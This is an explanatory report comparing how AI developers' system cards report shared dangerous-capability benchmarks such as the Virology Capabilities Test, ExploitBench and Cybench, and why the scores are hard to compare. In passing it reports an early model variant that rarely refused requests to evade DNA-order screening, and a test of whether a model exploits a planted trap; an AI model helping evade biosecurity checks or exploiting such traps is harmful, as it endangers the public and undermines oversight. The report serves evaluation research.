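# Benchmarks shared across AI developers' system cards and whether their scores can be compared

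## What a system card reports and what comparing two scores requires

An AI developer publishes a system card, sometimes called a model card, with a new model to describe its capabilities, risks and safeguards. The cards have grown long, and the one for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), runs to more than 190 pages on subjects including coding, election integrity and the model's view of its own circumstances. Part of a card reports tests for dangerous capabilities, meaning skills that could help someone cause harm on a large scale. Developers build some of these tests themselves and take others from outside groups. Because several companies run the outside tests, rival firms' cards report different scores under the same test name.

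The best known of these shared benchmarks are the following.

- The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, consists of questions about what has gone wrong in virology experiments.
- LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, is a large set of multiple-choice questions about practical biology research, such as reading figures and repairing lab protocols.
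- Cybench contains 40 tasks from hacking competitions, in which a model must break into deliberately vulnerable software and retrieve a hidden string.
- SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, which a model must fix so that the project's own tests pass.
- RE-Bench, from the evaluation nonprofit METR, compares models with human experts on seven open-ended machine-learning engineering problems.

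A system card describes one model at one point in time. Anthropic publishes a card with each release and a risk report covering all its models on a separate schedule, so the card focuses on how the new model changes the existing assessment. Cards can also change after publication. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and replaced the model's scores on HealthBench, a medical test, on September 22 because it had misconfigured the earlier runs.

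### How a score feeds a release decision

Developers run these tests because they have committed, in published policies, to matching their safeguards to a model's capabilities. Twelve companies published or updated such a policy in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Several also released models with additional safeguards that year, after they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

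The policies concentrate on a few areas. In biology and chemistry, the worry is that a model could supply expertise that an attacker lacks. Anthropic sets one threshold at models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and a second at models that could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. In cyber operations, OpenAI's highest level, Critical, covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. In automated AI research, the concern is the speed of AI progress. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation appears to have dramatically accelerated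 that progress.

Because no exam question measures any of this directly, developers use tests as stand-ins. For each test they set a score that would worry them, often based on an expert baseline, which is the score human specialists reached on the same questions. For the VCT, SecureBio recruited 36 virologists, who averaged 22.1%. A virologist at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. OpenAI rounds that higher figure to 31% and uses it as its warning level, while Anthropic uses the average, so a model scoring 27% would have crossed Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

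Exceeding a warning level does not settle the decision either. Astra exceeded three of OpenAI's four warning levels for help to novices in biology. OpenAI treats the model as High capability, the level below Critical, as a precaution, and says further laboratory studies with human participants could change that view. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the VCT against Anthropic's mark of 0.221 and passed most of the company's other biology marks, yet Anthropic concluded that it stays below the threshold for new weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews the major cards as they come out, agrees with the biology decision, but in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) he calls Anthropic's marginal risk assessments "a function of vibes" and asks what number would have triggered the second biology threshold. His complaint is fair as far as the published numbers go, since a reader could not have derived the decision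 from them.

These tests provide stronger evidence when a model fails them than when it passes. Anthropic used to report a set of AI research tasks as "rule-out" evaluations, because a model that failed them very likely lacked the skills to speed up research substantially. Opus 5 beats the top human thresholds on all but two of these tasks, so Anthropic now reports the results for historical comparison. It bases its judgement on the model's performance in the company's daily work and on measures of the company's research pace. Benchmarks also become less useful through saturation, when leading models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer distinguishes them. Anthropic dropped a cyber test called CyberGym for this reason.

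When a model reaches the maximum score on a benchmark, developers turn to other evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI suspected that some of those flaws were in the model's training data, so it assembled 20 more recent ones. It also had experts supervise the model as it attacked a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the company's Critical finding to all of this evidence together. In response to the finding, OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks, strengthened its safeguards and initially limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

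### The chain from item to published score

Each percentage in a system card depends on a series of choices. The first is which items, meaning single questions or tasks, to include. A developer may run all of them or only a subset, and the set can change from one card to the next. For example, OpenAI used 350 of SecureBio's virology questions for its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) in July and 322 for Astra in September.

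Question format can change a test's difficulty even when the subject matter stays the same. SecureBio uses two formats for its knowledge tests: multiple-response questions, for which the model must select all the correct statements, and open-answer questions, which graders mark against a rubric. OpenAI rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions from ProtocolQA, a part of LAB-Bench, as open-ended questions, which it considers harder and more realistic.

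Comparing two scores also requires knowing which version of each model was tested. Developers save snapshots, or checkpoints, of a model during training. They also keep a helpful-only model, a version without trained refusals, because a model that declines to answer a virology question may still be able to answer it. For its biology tests on Opus 5, Anthropic ran several snapshots and a helpful-only version and reported the highest score on each test. This helps a company estimate the most its model could do, but the published figure is the best of several noisy results and may come from a version no customer can use. In September, Anthropic took several scores for its next large model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from an earlier helpful-only snapshot because refusals had lowered the results of other versions.

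Developers test a model inside a harness, the software that gives it prompts, tools, memory and limits. Small changes to the harness can affect scores. On ExploitBench, Anthropic allowed 300 turns per attempt and ran a second condition in which the harness prompted the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early. Opus 5's average rose from 9.62 to 10.14 out of 16 verified steps towards a working exploit. A separate setting controls how much the model reasons before answering, and OpenAI now often plots scores as a curve across levels of reasoning effort.

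Developers also choose how many attempts to allow and how to count them. Some report pass@1, the expected share of tasks solved in a single attempt, and others report pass@k, the share solved at least once in k attempts. Both companies run ExploitBench, whose headline score is a percentage based on the steps achieved. Anthropic computes it from three attempts per flaw. OpenAI computes it from five, and gives full marks for a flaw if any attempt ends with the model running code of its choice. Claude Mythos 5's 78% and Astra's 100% are therefore based on different numbers of attempts. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest effort OpenAI tried, so the two additional attempts probably don't explain the whole gap, but readers can't determine its true size from the two cards.

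The last steps in producing a score are grading the answers and averaging the grades. The grader may be a program, a person or another AI model. OpenAI replaced the public grader of SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding software flaws, after deciding that the grader could not reliably trace a crash to its cause. Averaging also involves choices, such as whether to count refusals as errors.

Two developers can report different scores for the same model and the same answers if they use different marking rules. In a hypothetical test, a model answers 100 questions, each with five statements to mark true or false. It marks all five correctly on 50 questions, gets one wrong on 30 and gets two wrong on the remaining 20. A developer that gives credit only when all five are correct would report 50%. A developer that gives credit for each correctly marked statement would report 86%, or 430 of 500.

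Real cards contain milder versions of this. Astra has three published virology scores. OpenAI measured 55.78% on its 322 questions. Astra refused some of them, so OpenAI also gives an upper bound of 63.11%, which counts every refusal as correct. SecureBio tested a pre-release snapshot, excluded refused questions and got 57.8%. OpenAI's two figures imply that Astra refused about 7.3% of the questions. Excluding those, as SecureBio does, would raise OpenAI's 55.78% to roughly 60.2%, from two points below SecureBio's score to more than two points above it. With refusals treated the same way, the remaining difference must come from the snapshot, the question set, the test conditions or chance. Opus 5's 59% falls in the middle of these scores, so whether Anthropic or OpenAI appears to be ahead depends on which Astra score a reader picks.

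### What a direct comparison needs

The MIT researchers Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark score is an inference about capability, although developers often present it as a measurement. They describe the result on a single item as a sum:

score = θ + s(x) + r(h) + g(c) + … + ε

Here θ is the model's capability on the item. The term s(x) is a shift caused by the question's wording, r(h) is a shift caused by settings such as the randomness of the model's output, and g(c) is a shift caused by context such as the instructions that precede the question. The term ε is random error. Averaging over many runs reduces ε but not the shifts.

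In the formula, subtracting one model's score from another's cancels the shifts if both models were tested under the same conditions, which leaves the difference in capability plus some chance error. Otherwise, the shifts stay in the result, and repeating the tests does not remove them.

A direct comparison therefore needs the same items, the same scoring rule and equivalent conditions. Equivalent conditions need not be identical, because the effects of a shared prompt or tool cancel out only if it helps both models equally. A harness that one company has tuned to its own model may lower the score of a competitor's model. Giving each model the setup that suits it best, within the same limits on time and computing, can be fairer than giving both the same setup, though it is harder to check.

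The gap must also be larger than chance would produce. On Anthropic's index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, Opus 5 scores 162.1 (95% confidence interval 158.0 to 167.3) and Mythos 5 scores 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4). Opus 5's score is nominally the highest Anthropic has measured, but the company calls the two models statistically indistinguishable. Similarly, when GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model in July, scored slightly below its predecessor on 156 questions about failed lab procedures, OpenAI wrote that the difference could be noise.

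Cards seldom satisfy all these conditions for models from different companies. The competitors' scores in a card's comparison table may come from test setups that the publishing company didn't control. Anthropic states that it generally takes these scores from other developers' publications or public leaderboards, and runs the tests itself only in some cases. OpenAI warns that content-safety scores from its earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones, because graders, datasets and other details change over time. If one company's own results are hard to compare across a few months, outsiders have good reason to be careful when comparing results across companies.

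### Better on the test, more capable, more dangerous

Even a clean comparison shows only which model did better on the test. Whether that model is more capable and whether it is more dangerous are two separate questions.

Scores on one benchmark may not show which of two models is more capable, as with Anthropic's Opus 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic says it left its virology tests essentially unmodified, and Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the VCT against 0.56 for Mythos 5, a difference that chance could produce. Anthropic nonetheless judged Mythos 5 the stronger model for developing new biological weapons, partly because of a small experiment in which each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a protein-design project. The goal was to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a nearly identical related protein. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early snapshot of Opus 5, run twice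 at different effort settings, delivered 17 unranked designs in one run and none in the other because it got stuck checking its own work. Three runs are limited evidence, and the VCT concerns known pathogens more than new designs, but the experiment tested persistence over a long task, which virology questions barely test.

The meaning of "more capable" also depends on the statistical model used to score the answers. A plain average treats all items as equally informative. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, assigns each item a difficulty and a measure of how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. Jo and Wilson point out that under this method, two AI models with the same share of correct answers can receive different ability estimates if their errors fall on different items.

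How dangerous a model is depends on its capability, who can use it and what it refuses to do. Astra is far better at cyberattacks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, while Sol refused 59%. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos, the company's current flagship, are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A virology test that bypasses the safeguards would give both the same score, apart from chance, even though a malicious user could get much less help from Fable.

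## How outside tests came to appear in several developers' cards

No authority decides which tests AI developers share, so a test's spread depends partly on how its builders distribute it.

### Public questions and ready-made code

Cybench and LAB-Bench spread because their builders put them online. Any developer can download and run Cybench's tasks without asking permission. In its November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic called Cybench a "common benchmark" and said it used the benchmark partly to compare its model with other companies' models. The same card includes the four LAB-Bench tasks that Anthropic considered most relevant to expert-level biology. Anthropic also valued LAB-Bench because it is public and has human baselines.

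Published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, a problem called contamination. To limit it, FutureHouse released slightly fewer LAB-Bench questions than it had used itself, according to Inspect Evals' *LAB-Bench*. Inspect Evals is a library of ready-made benchmarks for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's free testing software.

The library can run any of LAB-Bench's eight public tasks, which contain 1,967 questions in total, with a one-line command that names the task and the model. It loads the questions and grades the answers, so developers don't each have to write their own code, which removes one source of differences between their results. Users can still make other choices, such as how random the model's output is or whether to run only ten questions from a task. The library also gives a single average for the task on DNA and protein sequences, whereas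 FutureHouse reported separate results for its subtasks.

### Restricted questions and the Frontier Model Forum

The VCT is harder to obtain because SecureBio controls access to its questions. They cover virology methods that could serve harmful as well as beneficial research, and their answers are difficult to find on the web. Restricting access keeps the questions from the public and off the web pages that developers collect as training data.

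Developers can still get the test through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit through which major AI companies exchange safety and security findings. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic describes the VCT as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum". The arrangement lets competitors use the same unpublished questions without negotiating for them separately.

Anthropic mentions a shared test but no shared procedure, and the companies run it differently. By September 2026 Anthropic had updated its version so that newer models could use their reasoning settings. Between July and September, OpenAI cut its question set to the size of the published VCT. OpenAI has also used its own names for the test, which a search of its headings for "VCT" would miss. It reported "Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology" in its December 2025 card for GPT-5.2, and by October 2026 it was using "Multi-select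 Virology Troubleshooting", in its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026).

The Forum's involvement has also given the VCT some authority outside the companies. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a public page that tracks models' scores, uses the VCT because the Forum shares it, and describes it as closer to an agreed standard than the alternatives. The page ranks models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in one list and cites the VCT's April 2025 paper as the source, although several of the models came out months later. At least some of the scores must therefore come from elsewhere, and the list does not show who ran each test or how.

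### When the test's builder runs it

SecureBio also tests models itself before their release. For the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave SecureBio's staff access to the model on October 26. They sent preliminary findings four days later and a final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17. They tested several configurations of the same underlying model, including an unreleased one without biological safeguards.

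SecureBio had a chance to influence the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. One of its benchmarks consists of requests for help evading the checks that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early variant of the model rarely refused these requests, unlike earlier models. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. The variants with full production safeguards had refused the task throughout.

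When an organization that built a test runs it on several companies' models, the same people choose the questions and mark the answers. This removes many of the differences that arise when each developer runs the test, although companies still decide which versions of their models to provide. Running the tests itself also lets SecureBio use ones that developers may not have. It now has newer benchmarks on human pathology, molecular biology and very rare expert knowledge. Its staff also gave GPT-5.6 Sol longer tasks, such as writing code to operate a laboratory robot (SecureBio, *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*). In *SecureBio AI*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) describe the group's work in 2025 as turning bespoke projects into "something closer to an ecosystem".

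In cyber testing, the security company Irregular similarly runs its own test suites on OpenAI's models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same version of the company's FrontierCyber benchmark. Anthropic used Irregular's work differently in the Opus 4.5 card, rating the difficulty of its hacking challenges with SOLVE, a scoring system that Irregular published.

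### Tests that developers take from each other

Anthropic's competitor OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a version of an earlier academic benchmark that people had checked for faulty tasks. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic used it both as an ordinary coding benchmark and in its assessment of dangerous autonomy. For the autonomy assessment, Anthropic selected 45 tasks that would take a software engineer more than an hour, because it wanted to know whether the model could do work lasting two to eight hours. The tasks match that range only loosely, since a task that takes more than one hour may still take less than two.

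The same card therefore used one test both to show that a model is useful and to check whether it is dangerous. Companies have an obvious reason to run popular coding tests anyway, and reusing the results for risk assessment takes little extra work. Anthropic also reports HealthBench, which OpenAI developed, among the general capabilities of Claude Mythos 5.1.

A newer biology test may be spreading in the opposite direction. Anthropic and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics tested whether Mythos 5.1 could predict which altered shells of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, would package their contents properly. Two months later, OpenAI listed a test called "AAV Capsid Packaging Prediction" for GPT-Rosalind-6, its life-sciences model. The matching names suggest a common origin but don't show that the two companies used the same sequences or scoring.

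### Biology testing in mid-2025

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), from the research group Epoch AI, reviews the biology evaluations that eight developers had published by the middle of 2025. It counts only closed questions with automatic grading as benchmarks, which excludes expert interviews and trials with human participants.

By that definition, benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. These shares are based on few tests. Anthropic reported ten evaluations for Claude Opus 4, of which roughly four were benchmarks, and OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini, of which roughly two were. Google's high share does not show that its testing was thorough, since Ho and Berg considered its evaluations, like Meta's, less comprehensive than OpenAI's.

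The three most common benchmarks were the VCT, parts of LAB-Bench and parts of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. Ho and Berg found that leading models had largely saturated the last two. Outside public benchmarks, they could rarely tell how one company's model would do on another company's test. For instance, they could not say how o4-mini would perform in Anthropic's trial of whether a model helps people plan to acquire bioweapons.

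As far as Ho and Berg knew, the other four developers in the review, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had published nothing about biology evaluations, though they may have run tests privately. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison of seven companies, *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, also lists no biology or chemistry evaluations for DeepSeek's R1.

### What the newer cards include

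xAI soon began to publish. By September 2025, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) had a section on dual-use capabilities, meaning skills with both beneficial and harmful uses. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company assesses chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, as well as cybersecurity and harmful manipulation.

Google and Meta have changed how they present their results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers CBRN, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation, with exploratory work on misalignment. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* notes that Google divided its safety case for the model among this report, a model card and a supplement on methods. The same essay groups the documentation for Meta's Muse Spark with newer safety reports, which give risk thresholds, scorecards and outside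 evaluations a more explicit role.

Anthropic has replaced most of the older shared tests in its risk sections. Between its November 2025 and September 2026 cards, it dropped LAB-Bench from its biology tests, Cybench from its cyber tests and SWE-bench Verified from its autonomy tests, but kept the VCT. It plans to drop another SecureBio test, on evading DNA-order screening, because it doubts that a high score means the designs would work biologically. Neither card includes RE-Bench among Anthropic's autonomy tests, but METR, which built RE-Bench, tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic in 2026.

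OpenAI has kept more of its older biology tests while adding private ones. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes two internal additions. For Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asks a model to predict whether each experiment will support a given hypothesis. In EUREKA-Bench, a model must invent methods in computational biology. Unpublished results are unlikely to be in a model's training data, but other companies can't run Bio-Probe unless OpenAI shares them.

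OpenAI also now makes it clearer which tests matter for its decisions. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate headings for the evaluations that OpenAI uses to assess its risk thresholds and for "additional informational assessments". A shared benchmark can therefore stay in a card after it stops influencing the company's conclusion.

The table lists shared or notable tests for Anthropic and OpenAI, and risk areas for Google DeepMind and xAI. Google DeepMind and xAI have since released newer models.

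| Developer and model | Date | Tests or risk areas | Status or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | VCT, four LAB-Bench tasks, Cybench, SWE-bench Verified | All in risk sections; SWE-bench Verified and one LAB-Bench task also under general capabilities |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | VCT, ExploitBench, ExploitGym | LAB-Bench, Cybench and SWE-bench Verified dropped from risk tests; other SWE-bench versions under general capabilities |
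| OpenAI, GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | SecureBio's virology questions, open-ended ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench | Virology test under OpenAI's own name |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | SecureBio's virology questions, ExploitBench, ExploitGym | Virology set reduced to 322 questions |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind-6 | October 2026 | Virology questions, open-ended ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench, AAV prediction | Virology test renamed since GPT-5.2 |
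| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | Bio-Probe, EUREKA-Bench | Internal, exploratory tests |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | CBRN, cyber, machine-learning research, manipulation | Results divided among three documents |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | CBRN, cyber, manipulation | No published biology evaluations in June 2025 |

The cyber benchmarks that Anthropic and OpenAI share have changed, and both developers now use ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* presented Astra's results on the two as main facts about the launch. OpenAI also uses difficult ExploitGym problems in an alignment test, which checks whether Astra avoids exploiting a planted trap. That result would not be comparable with an ordinary ExploitGym score, despite the shared name.

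For Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz quotes at length from a biology exercise in which teams of people planned research with the model's help. Such exercises can show how the model works with experts over many hours, but they are much harder for another company to repeat than a set of questions, because the result also depends on the participants and graders.

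### Good measures of risk or convenient ones

Developers might share certain tests because they measure danger well, or because they are cheap and easy to get. The VCT best supports the first explanation. Ho and Berg judged it substantially more informative than LAB-Bench or WMDP because its questions target tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that written instructions often leave out. Developers adopted it even though its questions were not freely available, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were still using it in September 2026.

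LAB-Bench and WMDP, the other two common biology benchmarks, fit the second explanation better. FutureHouse designed LAB-Bench to measure whether models could be useful research assistants. In its ProtocolQA task, a model must find errors inserted into published lab protocols, but as Ho and Berg point out, an attacker could look up the correct protocol. WMDP was meant to help researchers make models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, and Ho and Berg found many of its questions closer to a science quiz than to practical work. Several companies used these tests to assess whether a model could help someone build a weapon, though neither was designed for that.

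In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic used Cybench for general coverage and comparison, but treated custom-built network attacks as its key indicators of catastrophic risk. It wanted its custom challenges to be much harder than public ones and closer to real operations. Outsiders could therefore compare companies on Cybench, but less easily on the tests Anthropic considered most relevant to catastrophic risk.

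Even the VCT spread partly because a company that has the questions can run and grade them automatically. A more direct test of biological risk takes far more work. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic had PhD-level experts spend four days working out how to reconstruct a difficult virus, some with the model and some with only the internet. Ho and Berg argued that physical laboratory studies would be needed to answer the strongest doubts about AI's role in bioweapons, but recognised that companies might find such studies too expensive to repeat for every release.

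The VCT was also the only one of the three common biology benchmarks that models had not largely saturated by mid-2025, so companies may have kept it for its difficulty rather than its validity. Convenience probably explains better than validity how tests come to appear in several cards, since WMDP and LAB-Bench spread despite their weak connection to weapons work. How long tests stay then depends largely on their difficulty. Popularity helps tests both spread and stay, because a test that competitors already report is more useful for comparison, which was one of Anthropic's stated reasons for running Cybench. The number of companies that report a test is therefore weak evidence that it measures danger well.

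## Virology Capabilities Test scores across developers

Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and SecureBio all publish scores on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). In documents from 2026, the scores range from 45% to 67%. They vary partly because the models differ and partly because each organisation runs the test differently. Some organisations describe how they run it in much more detail than others.

### How SecureBio wrote the questions

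SecureBio wanted to measure the kind of help a researcher asks a colleague for after a failed experiment. That help often depends on tacit knowledge and on reading an ambiguous image. Many other biology benchmarks test facts that a student could look up.

According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own lab experience. The experts were virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research experience and an average of just under six. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, and writers and reviewers did not know each other's identities. SecureBio also removed questions that non-experts could answer with a web search. The final set has 322 questions, of which 221 include an image and 101 are text only.

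SecureBio left general molecular and cell biology out of the VCT, along with a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous. All the techniques in the test are ones that researchers use every day. The VCT therefore provides only indirect evidence about the most dangerous knowledge.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Each question describes a laboratory scenario and asks what went wrong or what to do next. In the multiple-response version, four to ten statements follow, and the model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. OpenAI describes this rule as SecureBio's preferred setting. For example, if only statements 2 and 5 out of six are true, "2 and 5" earns the point, while "2" or "2, 5 and 6" earns nothing.

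Guessing rarely works under this rule. A question with n statements has 2ⁿ possible selections, so a test-taker guessing at random has a 6.3% chance of getting a question with four statements right and a 0.1% chance on one with ten. The chance level for the whole test lies between those figures, far below the 25% expected on a multiple-choice exam with four options per question.

The rule also makes test-takers look less knowledgeable than they are. If every question had six statements and a person's errors were independent, someone who judged 78% of statements correctly would get the whole set right on about 22.5% of questions. Someone who judged 90% correctly would score 53%, and someone who judged 94% correctly would score 69%. Real errors are not independent, so these figures are only a rough illustration, but they show how modest differences in knowledge can become large differences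 in score.

The same questions can also be asked in an open-ended format, and SecureBio reports a separate score for the 101 text-only questions. A VCT score is therefore hard to interpret unless the publisher states the answer format and the set of questions.

### How the virologists did

The experts averaged 22.1% on questions in the areas where they considered themselves most competent. An expert in one technique therefore did not lose marks on unrelated ones, so the comparison favours the humans in that respect.

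The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8% on the whole test. SecureBio also compared each model with each expert on that expert's own questions, and o3 outscored 94% of the experts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% overall and outscored 81% of the experts, while an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% and outscored 75%.

These percentiles do not correspond exactly to overall scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat 75% of the experts with an overall score of 33.6%, yet OpenAI cites 30.8% as the score of the 78th-percentile expert. This is probably because the experts answered different sets of questions, some harder than others, while the model's overall score covers all the questions. OpenAI's 31% warning level is therefore a less reliable sign that a model outperforms most experts than it appears to be.

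Human experts scored lower on average than SecureBio had expected. Each answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and individual experts struggled to identify that consensus. Models were good at it, which SecureBio attributes to training data that contain the views of many specialists. If SecureBio is right, some of the marks that experts lost may reflect reasonable disagreement with the key rather than ignorance, and the score cannot distinguish the two.

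### The published scores

The table groups the scores by the organisation that ran the test, because comparisons within a group are the safest.

| Tested by | Model | Score | Published | Stated conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 33.6% | 2025 | Whole test |
| SecureBio | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 2025 | Whole test |
| SecureBio | o3 | 43.8% | 2025 | Whole test |
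| SecureBio | GPT-5.5, pre-release checkpoint | 52.0% ± 0.3% | April 2026 | 322 questions, at least 10 runs, "xhigh" reasoning, no refusals |
| SecureBio | GPT-5.6 Sol, pre-release | 53.5% | July 2026 | Best configuration, biological content filters off |
| SecureBio | GPT-6 Astra, pre-release snapshot | 57.8% | September 2026 | Refused questions excluded |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.5% | July 2026 | 350 questions, exact set required |
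| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 55.78% | September 2026 | 322 questions, exact set required; 63.11% if refusals count as correct |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5 | 45% | July 2026 | Comparison score in the Opus 5 card |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 47% | July 2026 | Comparison score in the Opus 5 card |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | 56% | July 2026 | Comparison score in the Opus 5 card |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 59% | July 2026 | Highest of several snapshots |
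| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 65.5% | July 2026 | High reasoning effort, no safeguards |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 67.4% | August 2026 | High reasoning effort, no production safeguards |

SecureBio's own series of scores is the most useful for following progress. The top score rose from 43.8% for o3 in 2025 to 57.8% for Astra in September 2026, although the treatment of refusals may differ between reports. For GPT-5.5, SecureBio averaged at least ten runs, and the "± 0.3%" appears to be the variation between runs. The GPT-5.5 checkpoint scored higher than every virologist who took the test.

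The Gemini scores in the table also come from SecureBio, not Google. SecureBio's newer result is for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the first model it tested that beat every expert. Gemini's overall score must have been below 52.0%, since SecureBio ranked the GPT-5.5 checkpoint above every other model it had tested. A model can therefore reach the top percentile while scoring well below 100%, and percentiles no longer separate the leading models.

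Among Anthropic's models, the largest step is the 12 points between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. TakeOverBench lists 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 43% for Opus 4.1 and 48% for Opus 4.5, all from 2025. If Anthropic produced those figures in the same way, its Opus models made no progress on the test between versions 4.5 and 4.8. Anthropic's July card does not state how many questions Anthropic used. It describes the VCT as covering virology questions "that include images". Strictly, that fits only 221 of the 322 questions, but it may be loose wording for the whole test.

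Even SecureBio's scores for nominally the same model can differ. In April, it scored the GPT-5.5 checkpoint at 53.2% on World-Class Bio, its open-answer test of very rare expert knowledge. Three months later, in the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI cited SecureBio's score for GPT-5.5 on that test as 59.7%. The later score may come from the released model rather than the checkpoint, another test setup or a different treatment of refusals. The 6.5-point difference is larger than most of the gaps between leading companies' scores on the VCT.

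### OpenAI's version and its two names

OpenAI seems to name the test differently depending on the product. It uses "Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology" in its cards for general models, including GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and "Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting" for its life-sciences models, as in the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026). The second name did not replace the first, since OpenAI still used the older name in the GPT-5.6 card in July.

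The size of the question set changed separately. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from April, refers to "350 fully held-out" questions from SecureBio, meaning questions kept out of the model's training. OpenAI used 350 questions again in May, for the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), and in July, then switched to 322 in September. It does not explain where the 28 additional questions came from or why it stopped using them.

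Those 28 questions probably have little effect on the score. They make up 8% of the larger set, so even if a model scored 20 points higher on them than on the rest, its total would rise by 1.6 points.

OpenAI also changed its reference score. In the April and May cards, it compared its models with a "median" expert score of 22.1%, although that figure is the mean. By July it had corrected the description and adopted 31% as its warning level.

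OpenAI plotted GPT-5.5's score in a chart without printing the number, and wrote only that all the models in the chart exceeded 22.1%. SecureBio's 52.0% is the precise figure available, but SecureBio tested a checkpoint that differed slightly from the model OpenAI released. It planned to repeat its tests on the released version.

GPT-5.6 Sol allows a better comparison because both organisations published a score. OpenAI measured 55.5% on its 350 questions, and SecureBio's best configuration scored 53.5%. The 28 extra questions would explain the whole difference only if Sol had answered about 22 of them (79%) correctly. That is possible but unlikely, so at least part of the two-point gap probably comes from checkpoints, settings or chance. The scores are still close enough to suggest that OpenAI and SecureBio run much the same test.

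SecureBio tested Sol with and without Codex, OpenAI's software for running the model as an agent. SecureBio reports that Sol scored about 54% without Codex. OpenAI cites 53.5% as SecureBio's strongest result, so Codex does not seem to have helped on these questions.

Better general skill in biology evidently does not guarantee a better VCT score. GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 with additional life-sciences training, scores 63.2% on OpenAI's test of real lab protocols, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI found Rosalind weaker than GPT-5.5 on only one of its six biological risk evaluations, the VCT. OpenAI notes that it did not train Rosalind specifically on virology.

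### Why xAI's scores are so much higher

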